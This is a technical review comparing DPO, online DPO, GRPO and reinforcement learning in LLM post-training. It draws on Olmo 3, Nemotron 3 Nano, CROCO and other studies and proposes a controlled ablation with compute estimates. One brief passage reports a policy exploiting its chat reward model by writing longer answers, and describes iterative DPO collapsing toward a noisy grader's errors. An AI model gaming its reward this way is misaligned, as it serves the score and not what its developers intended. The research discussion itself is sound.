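Fresh answers added 3.5 points without the separate model and 6.3 with it. Ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the separate model only to pick winners and losers, scored 72.7. Grading with the log-ratios instead cut its 9.4-point lead over offline DPO by 5.9 points. So the separate model accounts for a large part of the advantage, but fresh answers still help, and they help more when the grader is good.

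The separate model learned from the same pairs as DPO, so it had no extra information about preferences. Zhang and colleagues think the separate model is less prone to overfitting. When they assigned the labels at random, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate model's training loss stayed at the level of guessing.

Tang and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy at identifying the better answer in a pair did not predict how well it wrote. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result, because Tang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model being trained, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the model that grades its answers. Tang and colleagues also found that separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size.

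Zhang and colleagues then flipped some of the preference labels before training:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 11.3 |

At a 45% error rate, the labels are not much better than coin tosses. Offline DPO learned little from them, but iterative DPO got worse, with its win rate falling from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. Each round trained the model towards the grader's mistakes, then used the same grader to judge the results.

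### A case where offline DPO did better

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a result in the opposite direction in *CROCO* and attribute it to this kind of feedback loop. They adapted existing chat models to several European languages. For each prompt, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM generated 64 answers, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and one scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

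On Danish tasks, offline DPO with these pairs improved EuroLLM's average by about 0.6 points. Online DPO with the same reward model changed the average by no more than 0.2 points, and its results varied more. *CROCO* attributes the difference to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's biases, while offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the pairs.

That may be right, but the comparison is a weak test of it. The online run generated only 16 answers per prompt to save compute. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 only about 1.8, so the online run had weaker answers to learn from. The run also covered one model and one language, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the result suggestive. The gain at stake was only 0.6 points, which left online DPO little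 room to fall behind.

Another experiment in *CROCO* tests whether it matters which model wrote the answers, using only offline data. Training EuroLLM on pairs from a different, 3-billion-parameter model gave smaller and less consistent gains than training it on its own answers. Using another model's answers is closer to the *Olmo 3* setup, where other models wrote the pairs. However, the 3-billion-parameter model was sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, so its answers to each prompt probably differed less and gave DPO less contrast to learn from.

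### Research agents and the cost of fresh data

A research agent answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps, so each attempt is slow and costs money. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent trained without online reinforcement learning. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 research sessions generated with proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave them about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

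DPO raised OffSeeker's scores on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard web-search questions in Chinese, the score rose from 24.2 to 26.6. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH and beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks. The two agents had different training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of online training.

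The effect of reinforcement learning varies widely among the other agents whose results Zhou and colleagues collect. It took WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, but DeepDive-9B went from 15.7 to 15.1. Whether OffSeeker's 2.4-point gain is a good substitute for reinforcement learning therefore depends on which run it is compared with. The paper's title says, fairly, that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", but the results don't show that offline DPO is as good.

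The cost argument is also less clear than it looks. In a pilot, 50 steps of GRPO used about $350 of web searches and took 20 to 30 minutes per step on 64 GPUs, or roughly 17 to 25 hours in total, so the GPUs probably cost more than the searches. Offline training runs no searches, but someone still has to pay for those in the training data. At about 11 tool calls per session, the 33,000 fine-tuning sessions alone involved some 370,000 calls. If most were searches, they would cost about as much as the pilot's searches, but developers can reuse the sessions for as many training runs as they like.

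### Why the results can all hold

Differences in the reward explain much of the disagreement. A maths checker is hard to exploit, so Lanchantin and colleagues could safely train against it on fresh answers. Their chat reward model was easier to exploit, and the model learned to write longer answers, which it scored higher. They therefore adjusted the scores for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. A team without such a safeguard, or with a much less accurate reward model, could get the result in *CROCO* or even the collapse that Zhang and colleagues produced with noisy labels.

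It also matters how closely the reward matches what the test measures. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, the reward model scores the kind of quality that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure. The Danish tasks in *CROCO* mostly test things like reading comprehension and knowledge, and a model can earn higher scores from a general reward model without improving at those.

The data doesn't have to be perfectly fresh. Light shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments, nor did waiting 100 updates between refreshes in maths. A single batch of pairs can also be enough for a modest gain, as it was for OffSeeker, particularly if the starting model wrote them. It is less likely to be enough for a long run, because the model moves away from the answers it is learning from. New answers to a maths problem take little compute to generate, so there is little reason to keep training on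 old ones. They take more for a research agent, so a developer might reasonably refresh the data only once or twice.

### Which kind of "dropping DPO" each study tests

None of these studies removes a DPO stage from a full pipeline of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They compare alternatives to one another, which bears on the three possible meanings of "dropping DPO" to different degrees:

| Study | Relevant to |
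|---|---|
| Comparisons of DPO with PPO | dropping the loss and the offline pairs together |
| Tang and colleagues | dropping the offline pairs |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | dropping the loss, and dropping the offline pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | dropping the offline pairs, if a good preference model is available |
| *CROCO* | keeping offline pairs, if the model wrote them itself |
| Zhou and colleagues | dropping reinforcement learning rather than DPO |

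If a reliable reward is available, the strongest case is for dropping the offline pairs. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, so the DPO loss looks replaceable too, but there is little need to replace it.

Very little of the evidence here tests dropping preference information altogether. The closest test is Lanchantin and colleagues' maths-only run, which trained with just a checker. It raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9, compared with 50.4 after training on chat with a reward model. But the run started from a Llama model that Meta had already put through several rounds of DPO, so it doesn't show how well training with a checker works on a model with no preference training.

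## What happened when the DPO stage was removed?

Removing the DPO stage made Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model worse, and reinforcement learning made up little of the difference. The model averaged 71.9 on ten benchmarks after SFT and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when a DPO stage was added between them. This experiment, in *Olmo 3*, is the best evidence for keeping DPO. But the team trained each version only once and not for very long, and about a third of the gap comes from a single noisy benchmark.

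Four other teams have run experiments that bear on the question. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia describes a DPO stage that it tried and left out of the final recipe. Chen and colleagues measured how far DPO improved Thomson's starting point for reinforcement learning. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, compared DPO with GRPO on a small specialised model called DPLM. (This is not the team behind OffSeeker.) Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, used DPO to train agents for formal logic, with no reinforcement learning. Each test compared a different set of versions:

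| Test | Starting model | + DPO | + RL | + DPO, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | yes | yes | mentioned, no matching figures | no |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ganguly and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |

Measuring what DPO adds to a recipe that already has reinforcement learning requires both of the last two columns, and only the Olmo 3 team has them. The other tests can show that DPO improves a model, or that reinforcement learning improves it more, but neither result would show whether DPO is worth keeping.

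### The four-way comparison

The Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning on both its SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint made from it, using prompts that covered maths, code, precise instruction following and general chat. The last two columns below show the score with DPO minus the score without it.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL | DPO's effect before RL | DPO's effect after RL |
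|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +5.1 | +1.8 |
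| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +5.0 | +3.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 |

DPO was worth 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and 2.2 after it. The difference between those two effects is called the interaction:

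$$(74.1-71.9)-(72.7-70.1)=2.2-2.6=-0.4$$

(Calculating from the individual scores rather than the rounded averages gives −0.33.) If reinforcement learning had made DPO redundant, DPO would have had no effect on scores after reinforcement learning, and the interaction would have been about −2.6. On average, then, the effects of the two stages were close to additive.

Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model. The DPO model therefore gained slightly less, although *Olmo 3* describes DPO as priming the model for effective reinforcement learning. It started ahead and mostly stayed ahead, which is still useful. Higher scores are harder to raise, so comparing the gains may understate the benefit of DPO a little.

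DPO alone also scored higher than reinforcement learning alone, 72.7 to 71.9. Based on these figures, a team that could run only one of the two stages might reasonably pick DPO. It takes at most one pass through ready-made pairs, whereas the reinforcement-learning run for the released 7B model took about 15 days on nine machines. Software improvements later cut that to six days.

### Where the 2.2 points come from

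GPQA contributes far more than any other benchmark to DPO's average advantage after reinforcement learning. The advantage on GPQA is 7.5 points, and excluding it lowers the average to about 1.6 points.

GPQA is also the noisiest benchmark in the suite, by the team's own measurements. Repeated evaluations of the same model vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for AIME 2024. The released 7B model, which went through the same three stages, averaged 46.2 on GPQA over three evaluations, compared with 50.2 here. Using 46.2 instead would cut the GPQA advantage from 7.5 points to 3.5 and the overall advantage to 1.8. The substitution is imperfect because the released model is evidently a different checkpoint (it scores 88.2 on IFEval, against 82.3 here), but the lower score is still a reason not to rely on the 7.5-point advantage.

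The small average interaction also combines two larger changes that nearly cancel. On the four maths and programming benchmarks, where checkers supply the reward, DPO's average advantage fell from 5.2 points to 2.4. On the other six, it rose from 0.8 to 2.1.

The case that DPO is redundant is therefore stronger in maths and programming than the overall average suggests, since more than half of DPO's advantage disappeared in 1,000 steps. The gap narrowed partly because the SFT model gained an average of 2.0 points on these four benchmarks, and partly because the DPO model lost 0.8. Reinforcement learning lowered the DPO model's scores on AIME 2024, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, so some of the apparent redundancy may come from reinforcement learning undoing part of what the model had learned from DPO.

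The increase on the other six benchmarks comes almost entirely from GPQA and BigBench-Hard, where reinforcement learning lowered the SFT model's scores and raised the DPO model's. There was only one run of each version, so this difference could be luck. If it is real, it is the strongest argument in the table for keeping DPO, because it would mean that DPO prevents reinforcement learning from weakening some abilities.

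DPO raised the ZebraLogic score by 2.7 points and lowered the IFEval score by 2.0, but after reinforcement learning, the models trained with and without DPO scored about the same on each benchmark. Reinforcement learning can therefore erase both DPO's gains and its losses.

### Three patterns during training

The team also plotted scores during reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, two of which are not in the table. They behaved differently:

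- On AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, reinforcement learning brought little improvement and the DPO model kept its lead.
- On OMEGA, a maths benchmark whose training problems are part of the reinforcement-learning data, the two models finished with similar scores.
- On AIME 2025, the DPO model had little room left to improve, and the SFT model nearly caught up. In the table, the gap shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.8.

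The OMEGA and AIME results fit the idea that DPO is redundant if the later reward covers the same skill. The AlpacaEval result fits less well, because the SFT model didn't catch up even though there was a reward for chat quality. The full set of reinforcement-learning prompts included about 21,000 chat prompts, with a language model grading the answers. Perhaps that grader rewards different qualities from AlpacaEval's judge, or perhaps 1,000 steps spread over four domains left too little training on chat.

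The model trained from the SFT checkpoint finished ahead of the one trained from the DPO checkpoint only on ZebraLogic and IFEval, by half a point or less, though *Olmo 3* reports that it never finished ahead.

The team filtered out easy problems separately for each starting model, and the DPO model could solve more problems, so the two models trained on different sets. To check whether this mattered, the team also trained the SFT model on the set chosen for the DPO model. The plots show that it did about as well as on its own set, so the filtering is unlikely to explain the gap.

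### Other reasons for caution

The versions with DPO got an extra stage of training and 200,000 preference pairs. About 34,000 of the prompts in those pairs came from two datasets that the SFT stage hadn't used. The team didn't give the version without DPO an equal amount of extra reinforcement learning. A developer choosing between the two recipes would want to know what the same amount of compute could achieve if used another way.

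The DPO stage also added a round of selection, in which the team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose a checkpoint using its evaluation suite. The ten benchmarks come from that suite, so part of DPO's 2.6-point gain may come from picking a checkpoint that happened to score well on them. However, the team tested its reinforcement-learning datasets individually on an intermediate SFT checkpoint, so it doesn't seem to have chosen them to suit a model trained with DPO.

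The comparison covers only the 7B reasoning model. DPO had a much larger effect on the non-reasoning 7B model in the same family, raising its average on the same ten benchmarks from 41.1 to 48.6 and its AIME 2024 score from 6.7 to 23.5. The average gain of 7.6 points was about three times that of the reasoning model. Reinforcement learning then raised the non-reasoning model's average by another 6.1 points.

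Removing DPO might therefore hurt the non-reasoning model much more than the reasoning model. But the loss might be smaller than 7.6 points, because the non-reasoning SFT model starts so far below its potential that reinforcement learning could produce many of the same improvements. SFT had already taken the reasoning model much further, and neither later stage changed its average by more than about three points.

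### What longer training might change

With 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the SFT model gained 1.8 points and finished 2.2 points behind the DPO model. If it kept improving at that rate, it would need about 1,250 more steps to reach the DPO model's final score. This estimate is crude, because gains usually slow down and the DPO model would be improving too, but a gap of this size could plausibly reflect a delay rather than a permanent difference.

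Results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model make the delay explanation more plausible. The team first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The averages here cover the same ten benchmarks as before.

| 32B checkpoint | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.6 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
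| After DPO | 79.5 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps of RL | 81.1 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps of RL | 82.8 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 |

The extra 1,550 steps were worth 1.7 points on average, slightly more than the first 750 had been. On AIME 2025 they added 5.6 points, which is more than DPO had. The team stopped because it ran out of compute and says that performance hadn't yet fully saturated. If 32B models are still improving at 2,300 steps, a comparison of 7B models at 1,000 steps may well have stopped before the two starting points had a chance to converge. (The steps aren't strictly comparable across sizes, since the runs may have used different amounts of data per step.)

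At 32B, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but longer reinforcement learning brought it back down to 69.1, the same score as after SFT. At 7B, the advantage from DPO on AlpacaEval had lasted.

Even so, the 32B results can't show that DPO was pointless, because the team didn't run the same 2,300 steps from the SFT checkpoint. If long reinforcement learning lowers a model's AlpacaEval score by about nine points regardless of where it starts, a model without DPO would have ended at around 60. Even if the scores with and without DPO eventually converged, DPO could still be useful for reaching that level in fewer steps.

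### Nvidia's tool-hallucination experiment

Nvidia says it left DPO out of Nemotron 3 Nano because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. The experiment behind this remark was about a narrow fault that Nvidia calls tool hallucination, in which the model sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, when the prompt provided none.

The developers took 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and had the model answer each one 32 times. They used the answers to build about 50,000 preference samples of three kinds. For two kinds, one with tools available and one without, they ranked answers only by correctness. For the third, no tools were available, and any answer that tried to call one counted as worse. Training lasted 50 steps with a batch size of 128, and the loss included a small SFT term and a KL penalty.

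| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, correct | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| AIME 2025, tool hallucination | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA, correct | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| GPQA, tool hallucination | 8.3% | 0.7% |

These are good results for so little training. The run used only 6,400 samples (50 batches of 128), and the developers found that a dataset of 10,000 or fewer worked about as well as the full one. Producing the data also took little compute: the model wrote 64,000 answers, about as many as Nvidia's reinforcement learning generates in 31 steps.

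*Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't give a hallucination rate for the model trained with reinforcement learning, so readers can't check how closely the two methods matched on hallucination. The released model scores 89.1% on AIME 2025 and 73.0% on GPQA without tools, higher than the DPO model on both. But it also had far more training, so these scores are weak evidence about which method is better for a given amount of compute.

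The theory roughly predicts that reinforcement learning could do the same job. Nvidia's preference data came from the model's own recent answers, and the labels depended on whether an answer was right and whether it called a missing tool. A program can check both, so reinforcement learning can use the same information directly. The Olmo 3 pairs are different because they contain solutions by Qwen3 32B that Olmo 3 might not have found itself. Nvidia's decision may therefore have been right for its data, but it is weak evidence about whether Ai2 could drop DPO.

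Nvidia nevertheless describes DPO as a valuable complement to reinforcement learning. Its experiment doesn't test that, because it doesn't include a model trained with both. Nvidia would have had to also run the full reinforcement learning from its DPO checkpoint, which would have taken far more compute than the 50 steps of DPO.

### Thomson's starting point for reinforcement learning

Thomson's recipe uses DPO where most recipes use SFT, so dropping DPO would mean going straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. That is a bigger change than dropping DPO from Olmo 3's recipe.

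Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO makes the model a better starting point by giving it prompts from the later reinforcement-learning tasks, none of which they had used for DPO. They measured reward@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, reward@1 is their average, 0.475. Reward@2 is the average of the higher reward in each of the six possible pairs, 0.65. Reward@4 is the highest of the four rewards, 0.9.

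Chen and colleagues use this measure because a higher average can be misleading. If DPO made the model give the same decent answer every time, reward@1 would rise, but reinforcement learning would have no excellent answers to reinforce. The DPO checkpoint scored higher than the earlier checkpoint for every $k$ they tried, in all four groups of tasks (summarisation, varied queries, the quality of citations in research reports, and questions about the model's identity). Its rewards also kept rising with $k$, so the model was still producing varied answers.

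This is decent evidence that DPO gave reinforcement learning a better start, but the test doesn't measure where each model would have ended up. Olmo 3's DPO model started 7.3 points ahead on LiveCodeBench and finished 2.7 ahead. A similar lead for Thomson could also shrink, particularly over a long training run.

It might last longest on questions about the model's identity, since a model built from Qwen will hardly ever call itself Thomson by chance. But a few supervised examples would presumably teach something this simple as well as preference pairs would.

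The first of Thomson's two DPO stages also lowered coding scores by 2.9% and writing scores by 3.3%, though it raised multilingual scores by 9.1% and general reasoning scores by 5.1% in relative terms. Chen and colleagues think the gains outweighed these losses because scores on legal and other target tasks rose broadly.

They also put unusual effort into choosing the data, using an automated search to try different proportions of the training datasets, first on the small model and then on the large one. The search's combined score, which rewards balanced improvement across tasks, was 0.20 for a hand-tuned mixture and 0.70 for the best mixture. But the best mixture for the small model would have done worse than the hand-tuned one on the large model. If DPO's value depends this much on the data mixture, removing a carelessly built DPO stage could easily make no difference, and that result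 wouldn't carry over to a well-built one.

### Replacing DPO with GRPO

Zhou and colleagues tested whether GRPO could replace DPO, a simpler question than whether a recipe needs both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn written descriptions of dynamic programming problems into working code. These problems involve a series of decisions over time, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each month when demand is uncertain.

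The SFT data consisted of 113,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o. For DPO, the SFT model wrote up to eight solutions per problem in each round of sampling, and the team paired correct ones with incorrect ones. GRPO used the same roughly 8,100 problems but generated new solutions throughout training. It gave a reward of 0.2 for code that ran and another 0.8 for the right answer. The test set had 132 problems, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers solved:

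| Training | Easy (of 90) | Hard (of 42) | Total (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| DPO only | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| GRPO only | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| SFT only | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 60 | 17 | 77 |

After SFT, DPO increased the number of problems solved by eight and GRPO increased it by 32. DPO brought no gain on the hard problems. For a similar task, GRPO is clearly the better choice if a team can use only one of the two and has the resources for either.

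It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the method itself. GRPO took about eight times as long on the same eight GPUs, so DPO gained about twice as many solved problems per hour of training. Zhou and colleagues could have used the extra time to collect new pairs from the improved model and run DPO again, which in other experiments closed most of the gap with GRPO. They also say that all versions used the same hyperparameters, which may have held back one of the methods, because DPO and GRPO often need different learning rates. The DPO formula in the paper also leaves out the reference model, although this may just be a notation error.

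The comparison lacks a version that uses SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. DPO took little compute here and raised the number of solved problems from 45 to 53, so it might have given GRPO a better start, but GRPO might equally have reached 77 solved problems without it.

In DPLM, SFT did prepare the model for GRPO. GRPO helped the untrained model solve 19 more problems and the SFT model solve 32 more, so SFT made GRPO more effective as well as giving it a higher starting point. In Olmo 3, DPO had no such effect on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 7B model may struggle to discover good solutions from scratch, which would explain why GRPO worked better after SFT. Olmo 3's SFT model could already solve more than half of the AIME 2025 problems, so it needed such help much less.

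### Replacing DPO with more SFT

Ganguly and colleagues trained agents that translate a question into formal logic and then call Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. A teacher model wrote many attempts at each problem. SFT used the attempts that reached the right answer with meaningful help from Z3. DPO then paired those attempts with ones that were wrong, or right but barely used the solver.

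DPO slightly improved average accuracy at all three model sizes, from 96.0% to 97.0% for the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, from 97.2% to 97.7% at 9B and from 98.9% to 99.5% at 27B. SFT had lowered the 27B model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.9%, and DPO more than made up for that loss. DPO also made the agents more efficient, cutting the text that the 4B model generated per attempt by about 7%.

With scores this close to the ceiling, the more useful test is on five harder benchmarks. There the team also continued SFT for the same amount of training compute as DPO had used:

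| 4B model | Average accuracy | Problems solved on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |

More SFT (third row) made the model as reliable across four attempts as DPO did, though DPO kept a lead of 1.2 points in average accuracy. Further training on good attempts was therefore enough to produce the improvement in reliability, without DPO's contrast between good and bad ones.

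Continued SFT had worked poorly for Olmo 3, but a 4B agent new to writing formal logic probably had more to learn from imitation.

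## What should a controlled ablation hold equal?

Every recipe should start from the same SFT checkpoint and get the same reinforcement-learning prompts, graders and tuning effort. Data and compute need separate controls, because no single comparison can match both. Ai2 has published Olmo 3's checkpoints, preference pairs and code, so another laboratory could run the experiment below without building its own recipe.

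### Five arms

An arm is one of the recipes in an experiment. These five all start from Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model after SFT and end with the same reinforcement-learning stage (RL in the tables). The last column gives the explanation for DPO's gain that each arm would rule out if "DPO first" still finished ahead of that arm.

| Arm | Before RL | Reward during RL | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
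| RL alone | nothing | checkers and a judge | more compute, if this run is longer |
| DPO first | DPO on the pairs | same | – |
| Extra SFT first | SFT on the chosen answers | same | more text from a stronger model |
| Preference reward | nothing | same, plus a reward model trained on the pairs | the information in the pairs, however the model gets it |
| Distillation first | on-policy distillation from Qwen3 32B | same | access to a stronger model |

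The lab can copy the DPO settings in *Olmo 3*, which trained the 7B reasoning model on 150,000 preference pairs for one epoch in batches of 128. Ai2's version of the loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens and uses a $\beta$ of 5. For an 8,000-token answer, this works like a $\beta$ of about 0.0006 in the standard DPO loss.

The extra SFT arm is worth including even though the same training made Olmo worse, because nobody ran reinforcement learning afterwards, and scores before reinforcement learning are a poor guide to scores after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO. In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Training a 12B Mistral model on the SFT data for eight epochs instead of two raised its score after SFT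 but lowered its score after reinforcement learning. The lab therefore has to run every arm through reinforcement learning, including those that score badly before it.

Extra SFT is an imperfect control for DPO because it leaves out the rejected answers. A lab with the compute for a sixth arm could run DPO with half the labels swapped at random. This arm would use the same text and compute as ordinary DPO, but its labels would no longer show which answer was better.

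In the preference-reward arm, the pairs enter through the reward instead of through DPO's loss:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{task}}(x,y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the usual score from the checkers and judge, $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the preferences count. In the ideal two-stage formula, $\lambda$ would be the KL penalty in reinforcement learning divided by the one in DPO. Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so the lab has to tune $\lambda$. It should also rescale the reward model's scores. Olmo's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward with a wide spread would outweigh the checkers' scores.

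Distillation is the hardest arm to get right. The basic method compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token, but Olmo and Qwen split text into tokens differently. The lab would have to compare longer stretches of text, at points where the token boundaries line up, or use a teacher with the student's vocabulary. Qwen3 32B may also be too unlike the student to give useful feedback, as Nvidia found with some of its own teachers. In Interconnects, Timbers recalls a paper that dealt with this by distilling from a teacher's intermediate checkpoints in turn, starting with the least trained, but an outside lab is unlikely to have those for Qwen3 32B. If distillation does badly, the cause may be a poor match between this teacher and this student, so the result would be weak evidence about distillation in general.

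### Matching data

DPO's pairs contain 150,000 full solutions by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with a checker does not train on them, so extending it to match DPO's compute still leaves the training data unequal.

The preference-reward arm uses the same pairs as DPO, while extra SFT uses only the preferred response from each pair. Distillation gets more information than DPO because the teacher provides a training signal for every token the student generates. If all three performed worse than DPO, the outside data alone would probably not explain DPO's advantage.

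The prompts need matching too, because some of those in Olmo's preference dataset come from collections that SFT didn't use. The simplest fix is to drop them, which still leaves enough for 150,000 pairs. The lab should also remove any prompt that appears in both the preference data and the reinforcement-learning data, or some arms will train on it twice. Chen and colleagues kept the two sets separate for Thomson by building preference pairs from some recorded research sessions and reinforcement-learning prompts from others.

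A less obvious overlap involves the judge. Olmo's reinforcement learning uses Qwen3 32B, with reasoning off, to score open-ended chat answers. The same model, with reasoning on, wrote the chosen answers for DPO. DPO makes Olmo write more like Qwen3 32B, which may then score Olmo higher partly because the writing resembles its own. The arm with reinforcement learning alone also learns some of Qwen3 32B's preferences, through those scores. A judge from a different model family would avoid both problems, provided that every arm uses the same one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, warns that its DPO scores are comparable only within a single table, because the judges and evaluation suite changed between experiments.

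### What each stage costs

*Olmo 3* reports enough to estimate most of the compute used. The 7B reinforcement-learning run generated eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step for 1,400 steps, or 716,800 answers in total. It used 56 GPUs to generate answers and 16 to train on them. With the improved software, the run took six days, which is about 10,400 GPU-hours, or 7.4 per step, if the number of GPUs stayed the same.

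Ai2 reports that such answers average 14,628 tokens, so the run generated about 10.5 billion tokens, or 360 per second for each generating GPU. The estimates below scale that speed by model size and assume that the answers in the preference pairs average 8,000 tokens, half the maximum for DPO.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers from Qwen3 32B (150,000) | 4,200 |
| Rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B (150,000) | 80 |
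| Reference model's pass over the pairs | 75 |
| DPO training | 225 |
| Extra SFT on the chosen answers | 110 |
| Training a reward model on the pairs | 225 |
| Scoring 1,400 steps of answers with that reward model | 330 |
| On-policy distillation on 150,000 of the student's answers | 2,200 |
| 1,400 steps of RL: generating answers | 8,100 |
| 1,400 steps of RL: learning from them | 2,300 |

Ai2 doesn't say how long DPO took at 7B. At 32B, a learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so each run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. Adjusting for the smaller model and dataset gives about 190 GPU-hours at 7B, or up to twice that because the 7B run allowed longer answers. The table uses 300, including the reference model's pass. That pass is a quarter of DPO's computation, but the lab needs to run it only once per sweep because the reference model and the preference pairs don't change.

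Generating the chosen answers takes far more compute than training on them. The figure of 4,200 is probably too high, since a dedicated batch job can keep its GPUs busier than a reinforcement-learning run can, but even a quarter of it would be several times the compute used for DPO training. A team that downloads Ai2's pairs doesn't have to generate them, but a fair account of the compute this stage needs should include generation. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), which compares ways to prepare small agents for reinforcement learning, includes it. Collecting 5,120 examples from a teacher took 10.9 GPU-hours, more than a third of the 29.6 needed to train a 4B agent with GRPO throughout.

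Using Qwen3 32B as a distillation teacher takes less compute, because it only scores the student's answers and doesn't generate its own. Scoring would take about 300 of the 2,200 GPU-hours, and most of the rest would go to generating the student's answers. The total is about a fifth of the GPU-hours for the reinforcement-learning run, close to the 15–17% in *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), where 4B and 8B models were distilled from themselves.

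### Matching compute

How much extra reinforcement learning would make up for the missing DPO stage? The answer depends heavily on what counts as compute.

*Olmo 3* reports that generation used 14 times as much compute as learning, measured in GPU time. Seven machines generated answers and two trained the model on them, but those two were idle about three quarters of the time. They did about half a machine's worth of work, so the ratio is 7 to 0.5, or 14.

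The ratio is very different if we count arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per model weight and training on it takes about six, so training involves about three times as much arithmetic as generation. Generation is slow because the GPUs spend most of their time moving data. In Ai2's benchmark, the GPUs reached only about 1% of their peak arithmetic speed while generating.

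DPO also takes about eight operations per weight for each token, two for the reference model and six for training. A token therefore takes about the same amount of arithmetic in either stage, but far fewer GPU-hours in DPO. The last column below uses the rate at which Olmo's SFT model improved during reinforcement learning, which was 1.8 points over 1,000 steps.

| How to count the DPO stage | Equivalent RL steps | Gain at 1.8 points per 1,000 steps |
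|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, with free pairs | 40 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic, with free pairs | 320 | 0.6 |
| GPU-hours, including the cost of making the pairs | 620 | 1.1 |

Olmo's model with DPO scored 2.2 points higher than the one without it, so on these estimates extra compute would explain at most half of the gap. Gains usually slow as training goes on, which would make the share explained by compute even smaller. This is one reason to expect matching compute to matter less than matching data.

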